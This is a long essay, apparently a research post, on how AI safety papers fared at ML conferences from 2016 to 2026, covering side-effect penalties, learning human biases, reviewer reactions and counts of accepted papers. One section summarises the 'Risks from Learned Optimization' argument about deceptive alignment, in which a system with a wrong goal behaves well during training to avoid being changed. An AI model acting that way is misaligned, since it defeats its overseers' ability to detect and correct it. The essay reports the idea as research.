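Length was a serious obstacle for two of the three. NeurIPS allowed eight pages, and the game, theorem and experiments alone take up about nine in the debate paper. The long discussions that follow, of why the method might work or fail, may have been the most useful part for safety researchers, but they would have been the first thing to cut. The reward modelling paper does not begin to describe its ten approaches until the twelfth page. Like *Concrete Problems*, it surveyed open questions and did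 not test a new method against a baseline. NeurIPS and ICML had no survey track, though IJCAI did.

The amplification paper is harder to explain. Its main text is about eight pages long, and it has the usual parts of a conference paper: an algorithm, related work, experiments, a comparison with supervised learning and technical appendices. Reviewers might have complained that the problems were artificial, that no people took part, or that the method was close to Expert Iteration, a technique for learning board games that the paper calls very similar. NIPS had accepted *Inverse Reward Design* despite comparable limitations, so none of these objections would have ruled the paper out.

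It is unclear whether the authors submitted any of the three proposals to a conference. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) still cites the debate paper as a preprint, which suggests that it never appeared in any proceedings but doesn't show why. The authors knew how to get papers accepted. Christiano, Leike and Amodei had worked on the 2017 human preferences paper, and Leike, Irving and Amodei co-wrote the Atari paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2018. They may have sent finished experiments to conferences and posted proposals online, where they could use as many pages as they needed to discuss what might go wrong.

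## 2019: Rejected, revised and accepted papers on human biases and side effects

Mindermann and Armstrong had proved that a robot cannot infer what people want from their behaviour without some assumption about how they make mistakes. In a paper published at ICML in 2019, a group at Berkeley made that assumption as weak as they could and tried to learn the mistakes from data. Rohin Shah, the first author, is not the Shah who analysed the NIPS 2016 reviews.

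*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. People often underestimate how long a task will take, but a robot that treats all errors as random cannot tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. If the robot thinks the student overvalues short-term pleasure, it may conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

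### Learning how a person plans

The Berkeley paper follows the impossibility theorem in dividing behaviour into a planner and a reward function. Shah and colleagues first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This assumption alone does not rule out the anti-rational explanation, which fits a person's behaviour in every task. They therefore tried adding one of two further assumptions, either that the robot knows what the person wants in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal in all of them.

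The planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. Its layers imitate the repeated calculation that a textbook planning algorithm performs. In the version with known rewards, the method has two steps:

1. On maps where the robot knows the reward, adjust the network until it predicts the person's behaviour.
2. On the other maps, keep the network fixed and adjust the guessed reward until the network predicts the behaviour there.

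On the podcast AXRP (2020), Shah called this version unrealistic but useful for building intuition. In the other version, where the robot knows none of the rewards, the team pushed the network towards optimal planning.

The demonstrators were programs with known biases. They moved around small grids with good and bad squares, and a move sometimes slipped sideways:

| Demonstrator | What it did on the grid |
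|---|---|
| Prefers early rewards and does not foresee this | Set out for a large reward, then stopped at a small one on the way |
| Prefers early rewards and foresees this | Took a longer and more dangerous route to avoid the temptation |
| Overconfident | Took the shortest path past a large penalty |
| Underconfident | Made a long detour around penalties it would probably never have hit |
| Short-sighted | Went to a nearby reward and never noticed the largest one |

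The first two follow a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a person divides the value of money by 1 + 0.2*d, where *d* is the delay in days. Then $100 in 30 days is worth 14.3 and $110 in 31 days is worth 15.3, so the person prefers to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 91.7, so the person takes the $100. A robot that assumes consistent preferences cannot explain both choices.

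Shah and colleagues described their findings as "mixed" in the abstract. Learning the planner could improve guesses about the reward compared with assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss was much larger than the gain. A robot did better with exact planning and a slightly wrong model of the person, even when it knew some of the rewards. They concluded that, at least for the foreseeable future, robots would need something between purely learned models and known facts about human biases.

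An earlier version was titled "Inferring Reward Functions from Demonstrators with Unknown Biases", which sounds like the name of a working method. The published title is about whether such a method is feasible, and according to the abstract, it mostly is not yet. The new title does not by itself show that a conference rejected the first version. ICML's reviews are private, so it is unclear whether the more modest framing helped. Still, the paper would have had trouble meeting the 2013 NeurIPS criterion that an empirical paper should beat the best existing algorithm in some respect, because its contribution was to test an idea that many researchers found natural and report that it did not work well.

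The result left open how good a model of human behaviour has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied that question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, which ICLR accepted for its 2023 conference.

### Cooking with a partner who is not a copy

Several of the same researchers studied a related problem in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), which NeurIPS accepted. Programs had become very good at complex video games through self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. An agent trained this way plays as if its partner will act as it would. In announcing the acceptance, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley (CHAI, 2019) explained that this is fine in a competitive game, where an opponent's mistakes only help. In a cooperative game, a misunderstanding hurts both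 players.

For example, suppose two players meet in a narrow corridor and pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Two copies of an agent that learned to keep left will always pass each other. If people keep right 70 per cent of the time, that agent will pass them only 30 per cent of the time. An agent trained with a model of people will keep right and pass them 70 per cent of the time. An agent that watches which side a particular person favours could do better.

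Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simple environment based on Overcooked, a video game in which players must coordinate in a kitchen. They trained a model to mimic human players, and compared agents trained with it to agents trained without it. The agents trained with the model coordinated better with it. Carroll and colleagues found the same pattern with real people, though it was weaker, and traced the gains to agents adapting to what the human was doing. A planning algorithm also benefited, but only when it had the exact model of its partner. No designer has an exact model of a real person, so this finding is limited in much the same way as the study of biases.

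According to the NeurIPS (2019) meta-review, all the reviewers rated the contributions highly and expected them to influence later work. They asked for more experiments and a clearer account of earlier research on people working with robots, and the rebuttal satisfied them. One reviewer gave "really high marks" for the way the paper pursued its main hypothesis, that self-play is not enough for cooperation. Nothing in the meta-review concerns safety. The paper's stated aim makes it a borderline safety paper, because an agent that coordinates badly with people may just be a poor teammate. But it included an experiment with real people, which reviewers had found missing from the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning three years earlier.

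### Teaching a learner with its own rules

The second NeurIPS 2019 case, *Learner-aware Teaching*, had much weaker experiments. It considers a teacher who demonstrates a task to a learner with its own preferences and constraints. Suppose the best route to a goal is worth 10 points but crosses a room the learner refuses to enter, while another route is worth 8 and avoids the room. A teacher who ignores the refusal will demonstrate the first route, which the learner cannot copy, and the learner may end up with a poor compromise. A learner-aware teacher will demonstrate the second route. The paper gives two algorithms for teachers who know the learner's constraints and two for teachers who have to discover them.

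The paper reverses the usual alignment problem, because the teacher has to respect the learner's preferences. The constraints could be safety rules, but the paper's stated subject is teaching, so it counts as a safety paper only under a broad definition.

The three reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published contain several familiar complaints. One reviewer liked the problem and the performance guarantees but ended at weak accept, reluctant to go higher because the rewards had to be linear and the only test was a small grid. Another gave a fairly high score but did not raise it, because the rebuttal had not said enough about significance or larger problems. The same reviewer noted that real teachers make mistakes and asked how much this would matter.

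The remaining reviewer thought the main comparison sounded trivial, since a teacher with more information should obviously do better. The more interesting case, where the teacher has to discover the constraints, was mostly in the supplementary material. The reviewer suspected "a journal paper squeezed into 8 page limit due to prestige of NeurIPS" and recommended a journal instead. None of the three reviewers changed their assessment after the rebuttal.

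NeurIPS accepted the paper anyway. In the meta-review, the area chair acknowledged that the reviewers found the experiments weak, but said that the novelty of the problem and the significance of the contribution outweighed this. At least in this case, a new problem with a clear formal definition could make up for a toy environment and lukewarm reviewers. The decision on *Inverse Reward Design* two years earlier had suggested a similar trade-off, but outsiders could not confirm it without a public meta-review.

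### Side effects and the vase

Other researchers looked for ways to limit the damage from a wrong objective without first working out the right one. An online discussion of the DeepMind post *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* links this approach to the impossibility theorem. It may be very hard to guarantee that an agent learns the right goal, but easier to make sure it can still pursue that goal later, for example by keeping a robot from breaking things before it is corrected.

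Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defined a side effect as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. For example, a robot carrying boxes causes a side effect if it breaks a vase in its path that it could easily have gone around. The difficulty is penalising such damage without listing every object in the room.

One simple approach penalises the robot if it can no longer return to the starting state. But once the robot has broken one vase, it already can't return to that state, so breaking a second adds no penalty. The robot also has a reason to stop the owner from throwing out an old vase, the kind of interference that *Concrete Problems* had warned about.

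Krakovna and other researchers at DeepMind proposed relative reachability in June 2018. It compares the robot's present state *s* with a baseline state *b*, the state the world would now be in if the robot had done nothing. The reachability of a state *y* from *s*, written R(*s*, *y*), is γⁿ if the shortest way there takes *n* steps, and 0 if there is no way. The penalty is the average over all states *y* of

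max(R(*b*, *y*) − R(*s*, *y*), 0)

Suppose the robot can stand on any of ten squares and the room contains two vases, each either whole or broken. There are then 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 states. If γ is 1, so that distance does not matter, the penalty is just the share of states that the robot has put out of reach:

| What the robot has done | States still reachable | Penalty for losing the starting state | Relative reachability penalty |
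|---|---|---|---|
| Walked to another square | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken one vase | 20 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Broken both vases | 10 | 1 | 0.75 |

The second vase now adds to the penalty. If the owner throws out a vase, it is also missing from the baseline, so the robot isn't penalised for letting her do it. In the team's grid experiments, relative reachability was the only penalty tested that led to the desired behaviour in every scenario. But computing it directly requires estimating the distance between every pair of states, which is practical only in very small worlds.

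### Attainable utility preservation

Alexander Turner of Oregon State University measured what the robot could still achieve instead of where it could still go. His method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the robot a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are arbitrary goals that it will never actually pursue. For each goal, the robot learns Q, the total reward it could expect if it took a given action now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward with the penalty as

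R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × average over *i* of |Q_i(*s*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing, *i* numbers the auxiliary goals and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Take a room with one vase, where the direct route breaks it and scores 8 while a detour scores 6. Suppose that the auxiliary goals and their values are:

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after breaking the vase | Change |
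|---|---|---|---|
| Display flowers | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Stand at the window | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Clear the table | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The average change is 2.33. If λ is 1 and the detour changes none of these values, the direct route is worth 5.67, so the robot goes around. If λ is 0.5, the direct route is worth 6.83 and the robot breaks the vase.

The penalty counts gains as well as losses, so it also discourages a robot from acquiring abilities that its task does not require. At each step, it compares the robot's next action with doing nothing from that point on. If a robot had just caught a falling vase, a penalty that compared the room with one in which the robot had never acted would give it a reason to drop the vase, because the two rooms would then match. AUP would penalize dropping the vase, because that would change what the robot could do afterward.

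Neither penalty distinguishes good changes from bad ones. In the Robohub post *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Shah and his co-authors pointed out that a robot sent for coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, because using the water and the coffee maker would count as an impact.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

That group instead proposed using the state of people's surroundings to infer which side effects they mind. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues observe that people forget to mention preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. If a vase is standing in a busy room, people have probably been walking around it.

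Suppose that people have crossed the room five times. If they do not care about the vase, they take the short route half the time and break it, so the chance that it survives all five crossings is 1/32. If they do care, they always go around it and it survives. A robot that starts out thinking both possibilities equally likely and finds the vase whole should put the probability that people care at 32/33, or 97 per cent. After a single crossing the probability would be only 67 per cent, so the robot needs some idea of how long people have been using the room.

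Shah and colleagues built their algorithm on maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people act well but not perfectly. The robot sees only the state that people's behaviour produced, so it has to consider how they could have brought it about. In small environments designed to show its properties, the algorithm learned which side effects to avoid. It also learned how people wanted their surroundings organised, which a penalty for change cannot capture.

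However, this method also has the problem described at the start of the section. It relies on a model of how people act, so a wrong model could lead to wrong conclusions about their preferences. If the owner never enters the room, or keeps forgetting to throw out a broken chair, the state of the room is poor evidence of what she wants.

### Which of these papers reached the proceedings

ICLR 2019 accepted the paper on implicit preferences as a poster. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2019 Venue Overview*, it was one of 478 posters, while 24 papers received talks.

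A reference list in slides by Krakovna (2019) shows the publication status of other work on side effects early that year. ICLR had published one related paper in 2018, on agents that learn to undo their actions before trying again, and IJCAI had published Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method for asking about side effects. The list gives the relative reachability paper as a preprint and Turner's 2018 paper without a venue. It does not show whether either had been submitted to a conference.

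Another question in the slides was whether measuring side effects is useful at all, since an agent might learn to avoid them from human feedback. That depends partly on how well feedback covers situations nobody has seen yet. A person can give a robot negative feedback for breaking a vase, but the robot may break something else before anyone thinks to mention it. A general penalty for side effects would apply from the start, if researchers could make one work outside a toy environment.

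### A larger test in SafeLife

Turner and colleagues attempted this in 2020 with SafeLife, a set of game levels based on Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on the grid there lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive, and a small disturbance can spread a long way. SafeLife has billions of states, random levels and many chances to do damage, and some of that damage appears only later, whereas each environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* had dozens of states and one side effect.

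The agent earned reward for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Green cells were the equivalent of the vase, because the reward did not include them. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of an episode with their state if the agent had left them alone. Disturbing one green pattern typically added about 4 points.

Learning the values of many arbitrary goals would take far too much experience in a world this large, so Turner and colleagues used a single goal. For the first 100,000 steps, the agent acted at random, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps, the agent learned how much of this reward it could obtain from different situations. It spent the last 3.9 million steps learning its real task with the penalty, which gradually increased in strength.

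They compared the agent with one that used the same learning algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), without a penalty:

| Task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About equal | About 75% |

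An agent given a cruder penalty, based on how many cells differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects in some of the tasks where little moved by itself. When yellow cells kept appearing, the agent usually earned no reward and wandered around the level, so this penalty works poorly in environments that change by themselves.

Surprisingly, one meaningless goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suggested that breaking a pattern makes most goals harder for an agent to achieve, so the damage will affect almost any goal. Their evidence for this was limited, because results with four and eight auxiliary goals did not show the steady improvement they had seen in toy environments. Too strong a penalty made the agent stop moving. The method also limits only what the trained agent does, so it may still do a lot of damage while learning.

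### Five reviewers and a discarded theory section

The paper that Turner's team submitted to NeurIPS contained three theorems as well as the experiments. Four of the five reviewers found the theory unclear or unhelpful (NeurIPS, 2020), but they disagreed more about the rest of the paper. One called the experiments "ground-breaking", describing them as the first strong results on a non-toy task, and raised their score from 7 to 8 after the rebuttal. A second reviewer also raised their score. But two thought the paper lacked novelty because it applied an existing method to an existing environment, and another asked what a percentage reduction in side effects would mean in a realistic setting.

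Many of the requests match differences in a later version of the paper:

| Reviewers' comment | Later version |
|---|---|
| The theorems add little | The main text has no theorems, and an appendix has a proposition |
| Test another learning algorithm | Includes DQN, a form of Q-learning |
| Try several auxiliary rewards | Tests one, two, four and eight |
| Explain how the settings were chosen | States that the team tuned them on one task only |
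| Say whether agents were tested on their training levels | States that they were |
| Compare with reachability and with constrained methods | Does not run either comparison |

The reported side effects in the task with random yellow cells also changed, from 46 per cent of PPO's, as quoted by one reviewer, to 39 per cent in the later version. The submitted version reported three trials for each agent and task, while the later one generally averages five runs on each of four sets of levels.

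According to the NeurIPS meta-review, all the reviewers considered the experimental results significant and novel after discussion. The meta-review also relayed a suggestion to drop the theory section. NeurIPS accepted the paper, and the team reported in a post, *Avoiding side effects in complex environments*, that the paper would be a spotlight. In 2016 and 2017, theorems had helped safety papers with small experiments look like finished research, but this paper's experiments were large enough that its unclear theorems counted against it.

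### A second side-effects paper at NeurIPS 2020

The same conference accepted *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna and other DeepMind researchers, which had only gridworld experiments. The paper's method rewards an agent for remaining able to carry out tasks that someone might give it later, such as putting flowers in the vase. To remove the incentive to interfere with other people, the agent gets credit only for tasks it could also have done if it had followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

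The idea is closely related to relative reachability. If the world is deterministic and each future task is to reach some state *y*, the reward for that task is the smaller of R(*s*, *y*) and R(*b*, *y*). This equals

R(*b*, *y*) − max(R(*b*, *y*) − R(*s*, *y*), 0)

The first term does not depend on what the robot does, and the second is the relative reachability penalty. Suppose the flower task is worth 0.8 from the baseline. The robot can still get 0.8 if the vase is whole, but if the vase is broken, the robot gets 0, which is 0.8 minus a penalty of 0.8. The new paper thus gave a reason for the old penalty, which is that someone may need the lost options.

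All three reviewers whose comments NeurIPS (2020) published thought the problem mattered, but two had serious doubts about the method. One noted that the method needed the best policy for every possible future task, which seemed a lot to expect of a designer who could not write one reward function. This reviewer also wondered whether a robot would ever use eggs for breakfast if it might need them for a cake. Another asked whether gridworlds were normal in this kind of research, and said that a robot in a museum would need a future task for every statue to learn to avoid them all.

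The third reviewer, who knew the earlier work, saw the conceptual analysis as the contribution and so did not consider the simple grids a major problem. The reviewer did want more discussion of relative reachability in the main text. In particular, the new framework could not represent a baseline that starts afresh at each step. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the rebuttal clarified matters and proposed changes that satisfied the reviewers, who then agreed to accept the paper. Gridworlds were therefore still an obstacle to acceptance in 2020, but one that a rebuttal could overcome.

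### "Risks from Learned Optimization"

All these methods try to improve the reward or constraints that an agent learns from. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which Evan Hubinger, Scott Garrabrant and three colleagues released in June 2019, argued that a correct reward might not be enough. Training searches for a system that scores well, and that system may itself search for ways to achieve some goal. The paper called such a system a mesa-optimizer. Because training selects it for its behaviour, its internal goal may differ from the one the designers rewarded.

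Suppose a garden robot earns reward for delivering parcels to a shed, and every training garden has a red gate beside the shed. A robot that has learned to head for the shed and one that has learned to head for the gate will score equally well. In a garden where the gate is somewhere else, the second robot will navigate skilfully to the wrong place. The designers' reward function was right, but the robot learned a different goal that also fit it in training.

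The paper named the two halves of the problem, and alignment researchers still use those names. Outer alignment means that the reward matches what people want, and inner alignment means that the learned goal matches the reward. The paper compared the problem to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who want many other things and use contraception.

The most worrying case in the paper is deceptive alignment. A capable system with the wrong goal might understand that it is in training and that its designers would change it if it behaved poorly. It would then have a reason to behave well until training was over, so good test results would not distinguish it from a system with the right goal. The argument assumes that the system has a goal that extends beyond the current episode and knows enough about its own training. The paper discussed when these conditions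 might hold but included no experiments showing that a trained network met them.

Hubinger and his co-authors published the work as a preprint and as a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss such problems. Readers could question each step of the long argument in the comments. It is unclear whether the work was ever submitted to a conference. It contained definitions, examples and hypotheses, but no theorem for a conference reviewer to check and no baseline for comparison.

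## 2020 to 2026: Counts of the safety papers accepted

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, classified every paper accepted since 2019 by the three main conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It found that they accepted nine safety papers in total in 2019, and that the number then grew rapidly. The post covers only acceptances, and nobody has counted how many safety papers these conferences rejected.

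### A language model's count

The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety, which here means misalignment and risks from frontier systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper.

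| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The 2026 row covers only ICLR and ICML, because NeurIPS had not yet met. NeurIPS will probably add several hundred papers without changing the percentage much, because the three conferences have had similar shares.

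The yearly number of safety papers grew 111-fold. The conferences grew about 4.4-fold, so safety papers would have gone from 9 to 40 if their share had stayed the same. The rest of the increase came from growth in that share, which was still only 1 per cent in 2022 and rose most between 2023 and 2024.

Much of the growth was in subjects that hardly appear in the earlier sections. Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and 298 were about resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. Only 27 were about agent foundations, the kind of mathematical work that MIRI did.

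The post gives no error rate for the model, and even a low one would matter in the early years. If the model wrongly labelled one in 300 of the other papers from 2019 as safety papers, that alone would add nine to the count. It may also have missed some safety papers.

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, provides a partial check. The study asked whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and found that it almost never does. To answer this, Silva classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: the three main ones, AAAI, three on language processing and three on ethics. The safety shares were close to those in the post:

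| Year | Three main conferences (post) | Ten conferences (Silva) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The agreement is limited evidence that the counts are accurate, because Silva used models from the same family and four very similar classes, so the two counts could share mistakes. Silva also ran samples through an unrelated model, Gemma 4. Its labels matched in 98 per cent of decisions about whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all, but in only 85 per cent of decisions about whether that concern was more than a minor part of the paper.

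The two counts also differ on the main topic of the early papers. In the post, resistance to hostile inputs was the largest area from 2020 to 2022. In Silva's count, research on understanding models made up more than half of the safety papers in 2020, probably because the study put the robustness of ordinary image classifiers under reliability.

### The nine papers of 2019

The post does not name the nine papers, but the team's website has a searchable list of all 2,328 papers with the model's reasons. A specialist would probably start a list for 2019 with three Berkeley papers from the previous section, on implicit preferences (ICLR), learning human biases (ICML) and cooperative cooking (NeurIPS). The model may not have classified all three as safety papers, because its safety class was meant for misalignment and frontier systems, and an abstract about a cooking game may not seem to be about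 either.

Other specialists would have listed far more than nine. ICLR hosted a workshop on safe machine learning that year, and *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes how its organisers divided the subject into three areas. Specification covered reward hacking, side effects, preference learning and fairness; robustness covered verification, safe exploration and worst-case performance; and the third area was assurance. The 2026 classification would put much of this under reliability or ethics.

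The team also searched each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements for ties to a fixed list of safety organisations, programmes and funders, and had a language model check the matches. Five of the nine papers from 2019 had such a tie (56 per cent), compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text the team could retrieve (16 per cent). The search missed an estimated 10 per cent of ties, and one paper more or less would move the 2019 figure by 11 points. Still, most of the growth clearly came from researchers outside the organisations that had started the field.

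### What the safety organisations wrote

Riedel and Deibel's 2020 database lists research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They tried to find everything that 17 organisations, such as MIRI, DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley's CHAI, had written in a traditional format between 2016 and 2020. They found about 360 items, including journal articles, conference papers, books, white papers and preprints. Their post charts the types for each organisation but gives no overall totals, so it does not show what fraction of the 360 appeared in conference proceedings.

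The database also contains about 570 other items, which the compilers collected less systematically. Of its 358 web items, 161 were posts on three forums: 106 on the AI Alignment Forum, 38 on LessWrong and 17 on the Effective Altruism Forum. These figures are a poor measure of how much research appeared on forums, because the compilers included a post only if they happened to come across it and thought it notable enough.

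For 2019, Riedel and Deibel found 73 traditionally formatted papers on technical safety from the 17 organisations. The 2026 post found five papers with ties to safety organisations at the main conferences that year. These two counts can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate, because the 73 include journal articles, papers at other conferences and preprints that may never have been submitted anywhere, and the two projects used different definitions and lists of organisations.

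The two sources also differ on the direction of change. In the database, the number of such papers fell from 73 to 50 in 2020, and most of the fall was in conference papers. In the 2026 count, safety papers at the main conferences rose from 9 to 26 over the same year. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall. They suggested the pandemic, a move towards blog posts and delays in hearing about recent papers, but the number of papers on strategy and governance had not fallen, which is evidence against the pandemic and the delays as causes. When they included papers from all organisations, the drop was smaller, from 92 to 82.

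### How the definition changes the total

A paper had to be motivated by the safety of transformative AI to enter the database, but it didn't have to mention the subject. Riedel and Deibel excluded papers that somebody would probably have written anyway. They wanted to include work by researchers at institutions where talk of transformative AI would seem strange, without having to list every paper that might be useful.

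Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, objected in the comments. The database included a robustness paper by Dan Hendrycks with co-authors from DeepMind, but left out one that Hendrycks had led the same year without DeepMind co-authors, which had four times as many citations. It also left out influential work on verification, the attempt to prove that small changes to an input cannot change a network's answer. Steinhardt thought that judging motives favoured well-known safety organisations. He argued that verification papers from MIRI would have qualified even if they had attracted little interest, whereas the papers that started the subject did not qualify.

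Riedel accepted that this would be inconsistent but preferred to fix it by excluding more papers, among them most of DeepMind's work on the same topics. Riedel also pointed out that neither compiler was expert enough to recognise an important verification paper from its abstract. Selecting papers by motive keeps the list manageable but leaves out some of the most useful work, and selecting by usefulness instead would require an expert to judge thousands of papers.

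Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used a much broader definition. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms. Silva's total of 2,182 safety papers for nearly the same years looks similar, but the two studies mostly counted different papers. Silva matched 1,882 papers that the earlier study had classed as safety, and the new classification put them in these classes:

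| Class in the new study | Share of the 1,882 papers |
|---|---|
| Safety | 27% |
| Reliability and explainability | 31% |
| General machine learning | 32% |
| Ethics | 10% |

Another problem with keyword searches is that safety researchers share much of their vocabulary with other machine learning researchers. "Distributional shift" is one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems*, but *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a study by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, left out the term because people use it throughout machine learning.

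Papers on a safety method can also stop being counted as safety papers once the method is widely used. Learning from human preferences, the subject of the 2017 NIPS paper, became a standard way to train chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety* gives a rough count of preprints on the method, which rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to the method having become ordinary practice. A classifier that looks for a safety aim may count the original paper but leave out many of its successors, in which case the table understates the growth.

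### Counts that reach back before 2019

Nobody appears to have published a similar classification of every paper accepted from 2015 to 2018. The closest substitutes are Krakovna's partial selections from the NIPS main programme, which made up 0.4 per cent of accepted papers in 2016 and 0.6 per cent in 2017. These shares are about the same as the 0.3 to 0.7 per cent in the 2026 count for 2019 to 2021, so safety's share of the main conferences may have changed little for five or six years.

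Several wider surveys cover the earlier period:

- *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (2020) searched publication databases for work from 1985 to 2019 and found a marked increase from 2015. Its search terms included AI ethics, policy and privacy, and 48 per cent of the documents were conference papers.
- *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of published research, found growth from 2016, with many papers on safe reinforcement learning.
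- Askarpour (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, listed 140 papers from 2015 to 2020. They came from safety engineering and software engineering venues as well as ICML, IJCAI, NeurIPS and ICLR.

These surveys mix conferences with journals or use "safety" in other senses, so their counts cannot fill in the missing years. Growth in the number of safety papers also means little by itself in this period, because the total number of papers at AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS rose from 1,206 in 2014, when IJCAI did not meet, to 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026).

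The largest total comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-tracking project that defines safety broadly enough to include almost anything commonly linked to AI safety or security. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research, and that output roughly quadrupled over those years. The 2026 post found 215 safety papers at the main conferences from 2019 to 2023. Most of the difference comes from ETO's much larger collection of articles, but its definition also contributes. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that staff wrote their own definition because no authoritative one existed. They labelled articles by hand and trained a classifier on the labels.

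### What the missing submissions hide

None of these sources gives an acceptance rate for safety papers, because nobody knows how many safety papers authors submitted. The share of accepted papers depends on two things:

share of accepted papers = share of submissions × (safety acceptance rate ÷ overall acceptance rate)

A low share can therefore mean that few people submitted safety papers or that reviewers turned most of them down. In 2019 the main conferences received about 11,600 submissions and accepted 23 per cent. The nine accepted safety papers would fit any of these cases:

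| Safety papers submitted in 2019 | Acceptance rate for safety papers |
|---|---|
| 20 | 45% |
| 39 | 23%, the same as for other papers |
| 90 | 10% |
| 970 | 0.9% |

The last row can be ruled out. It assumes that safety papers already made up 8.3 per cent of submissions in 2019, or 970 submissions, and that the whole 25-fold rise in their share of accepted papers came from reviewers changing their minds. Riedel and Deibel found only 92 technical safety papers of all traditional kinds for that year. Their list has gaps, and authors often submit a paper more than once, but these can't plausibly explain so large a difference. Most of the growth must have come from people writing and submitting more safety papers.

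The other three rows, the ones that bear on whether reviewers were biased, are harder to choose between. Even knowing the exact number of submissions might not be enough to choose between them for a single year. If authors submitted 39 safety papers and each had a 23 per cent chance of acceptance, luck alone could easily have produced anywhere from four to 14 acceptances.

Counting preprints does not solve the problem either. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 known safety papers, collected some 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to pick out the ones about safety. Its database now holds close to 4,000 papers, most of them on arXiv. But authors often post preprints of papers that conferences later accept, so the database mixes accepted, rejected and never-submitted work.

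ICLR makes its rejected submissions public, so researchers could run the same classifier on them to identify many of the rejected safety papers. They could then compare the acceptance rate for safety papers with the rate for other papers. The samples would be very small for the early years but would include hundreds of papers for the later ones.

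## 2019 to 2026: Explanations for the work that stayed outside the proceedings

Without a count of rejections, explanations of why so much of the work stayed outside the proceedings must rely on other evidence. Reviewers may have preferred measurable gains and theorems, or authors may have chosen not to submit. Some of the work may not have been rigorous or clear enough, and some may have been rejected by chance. These explanations overlap. For example, a researcher who expects reviewers to ask for a benchmark score may never submit an essay.

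### What influential papers emphasised

The most detailed evidence about the field's tastes comes from Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took 100 of the most cited papers that NeurIPS and ICML published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each. Whenever a sentence presented some property as desirable, such as speed or simplicity, they labelled the sentence with that value. They labelled more than 3,500 sentences and found 59 values. The most common were:

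| Value | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Performance, including accuracy and state-of-the-art results | 96% |
| Generalisation | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
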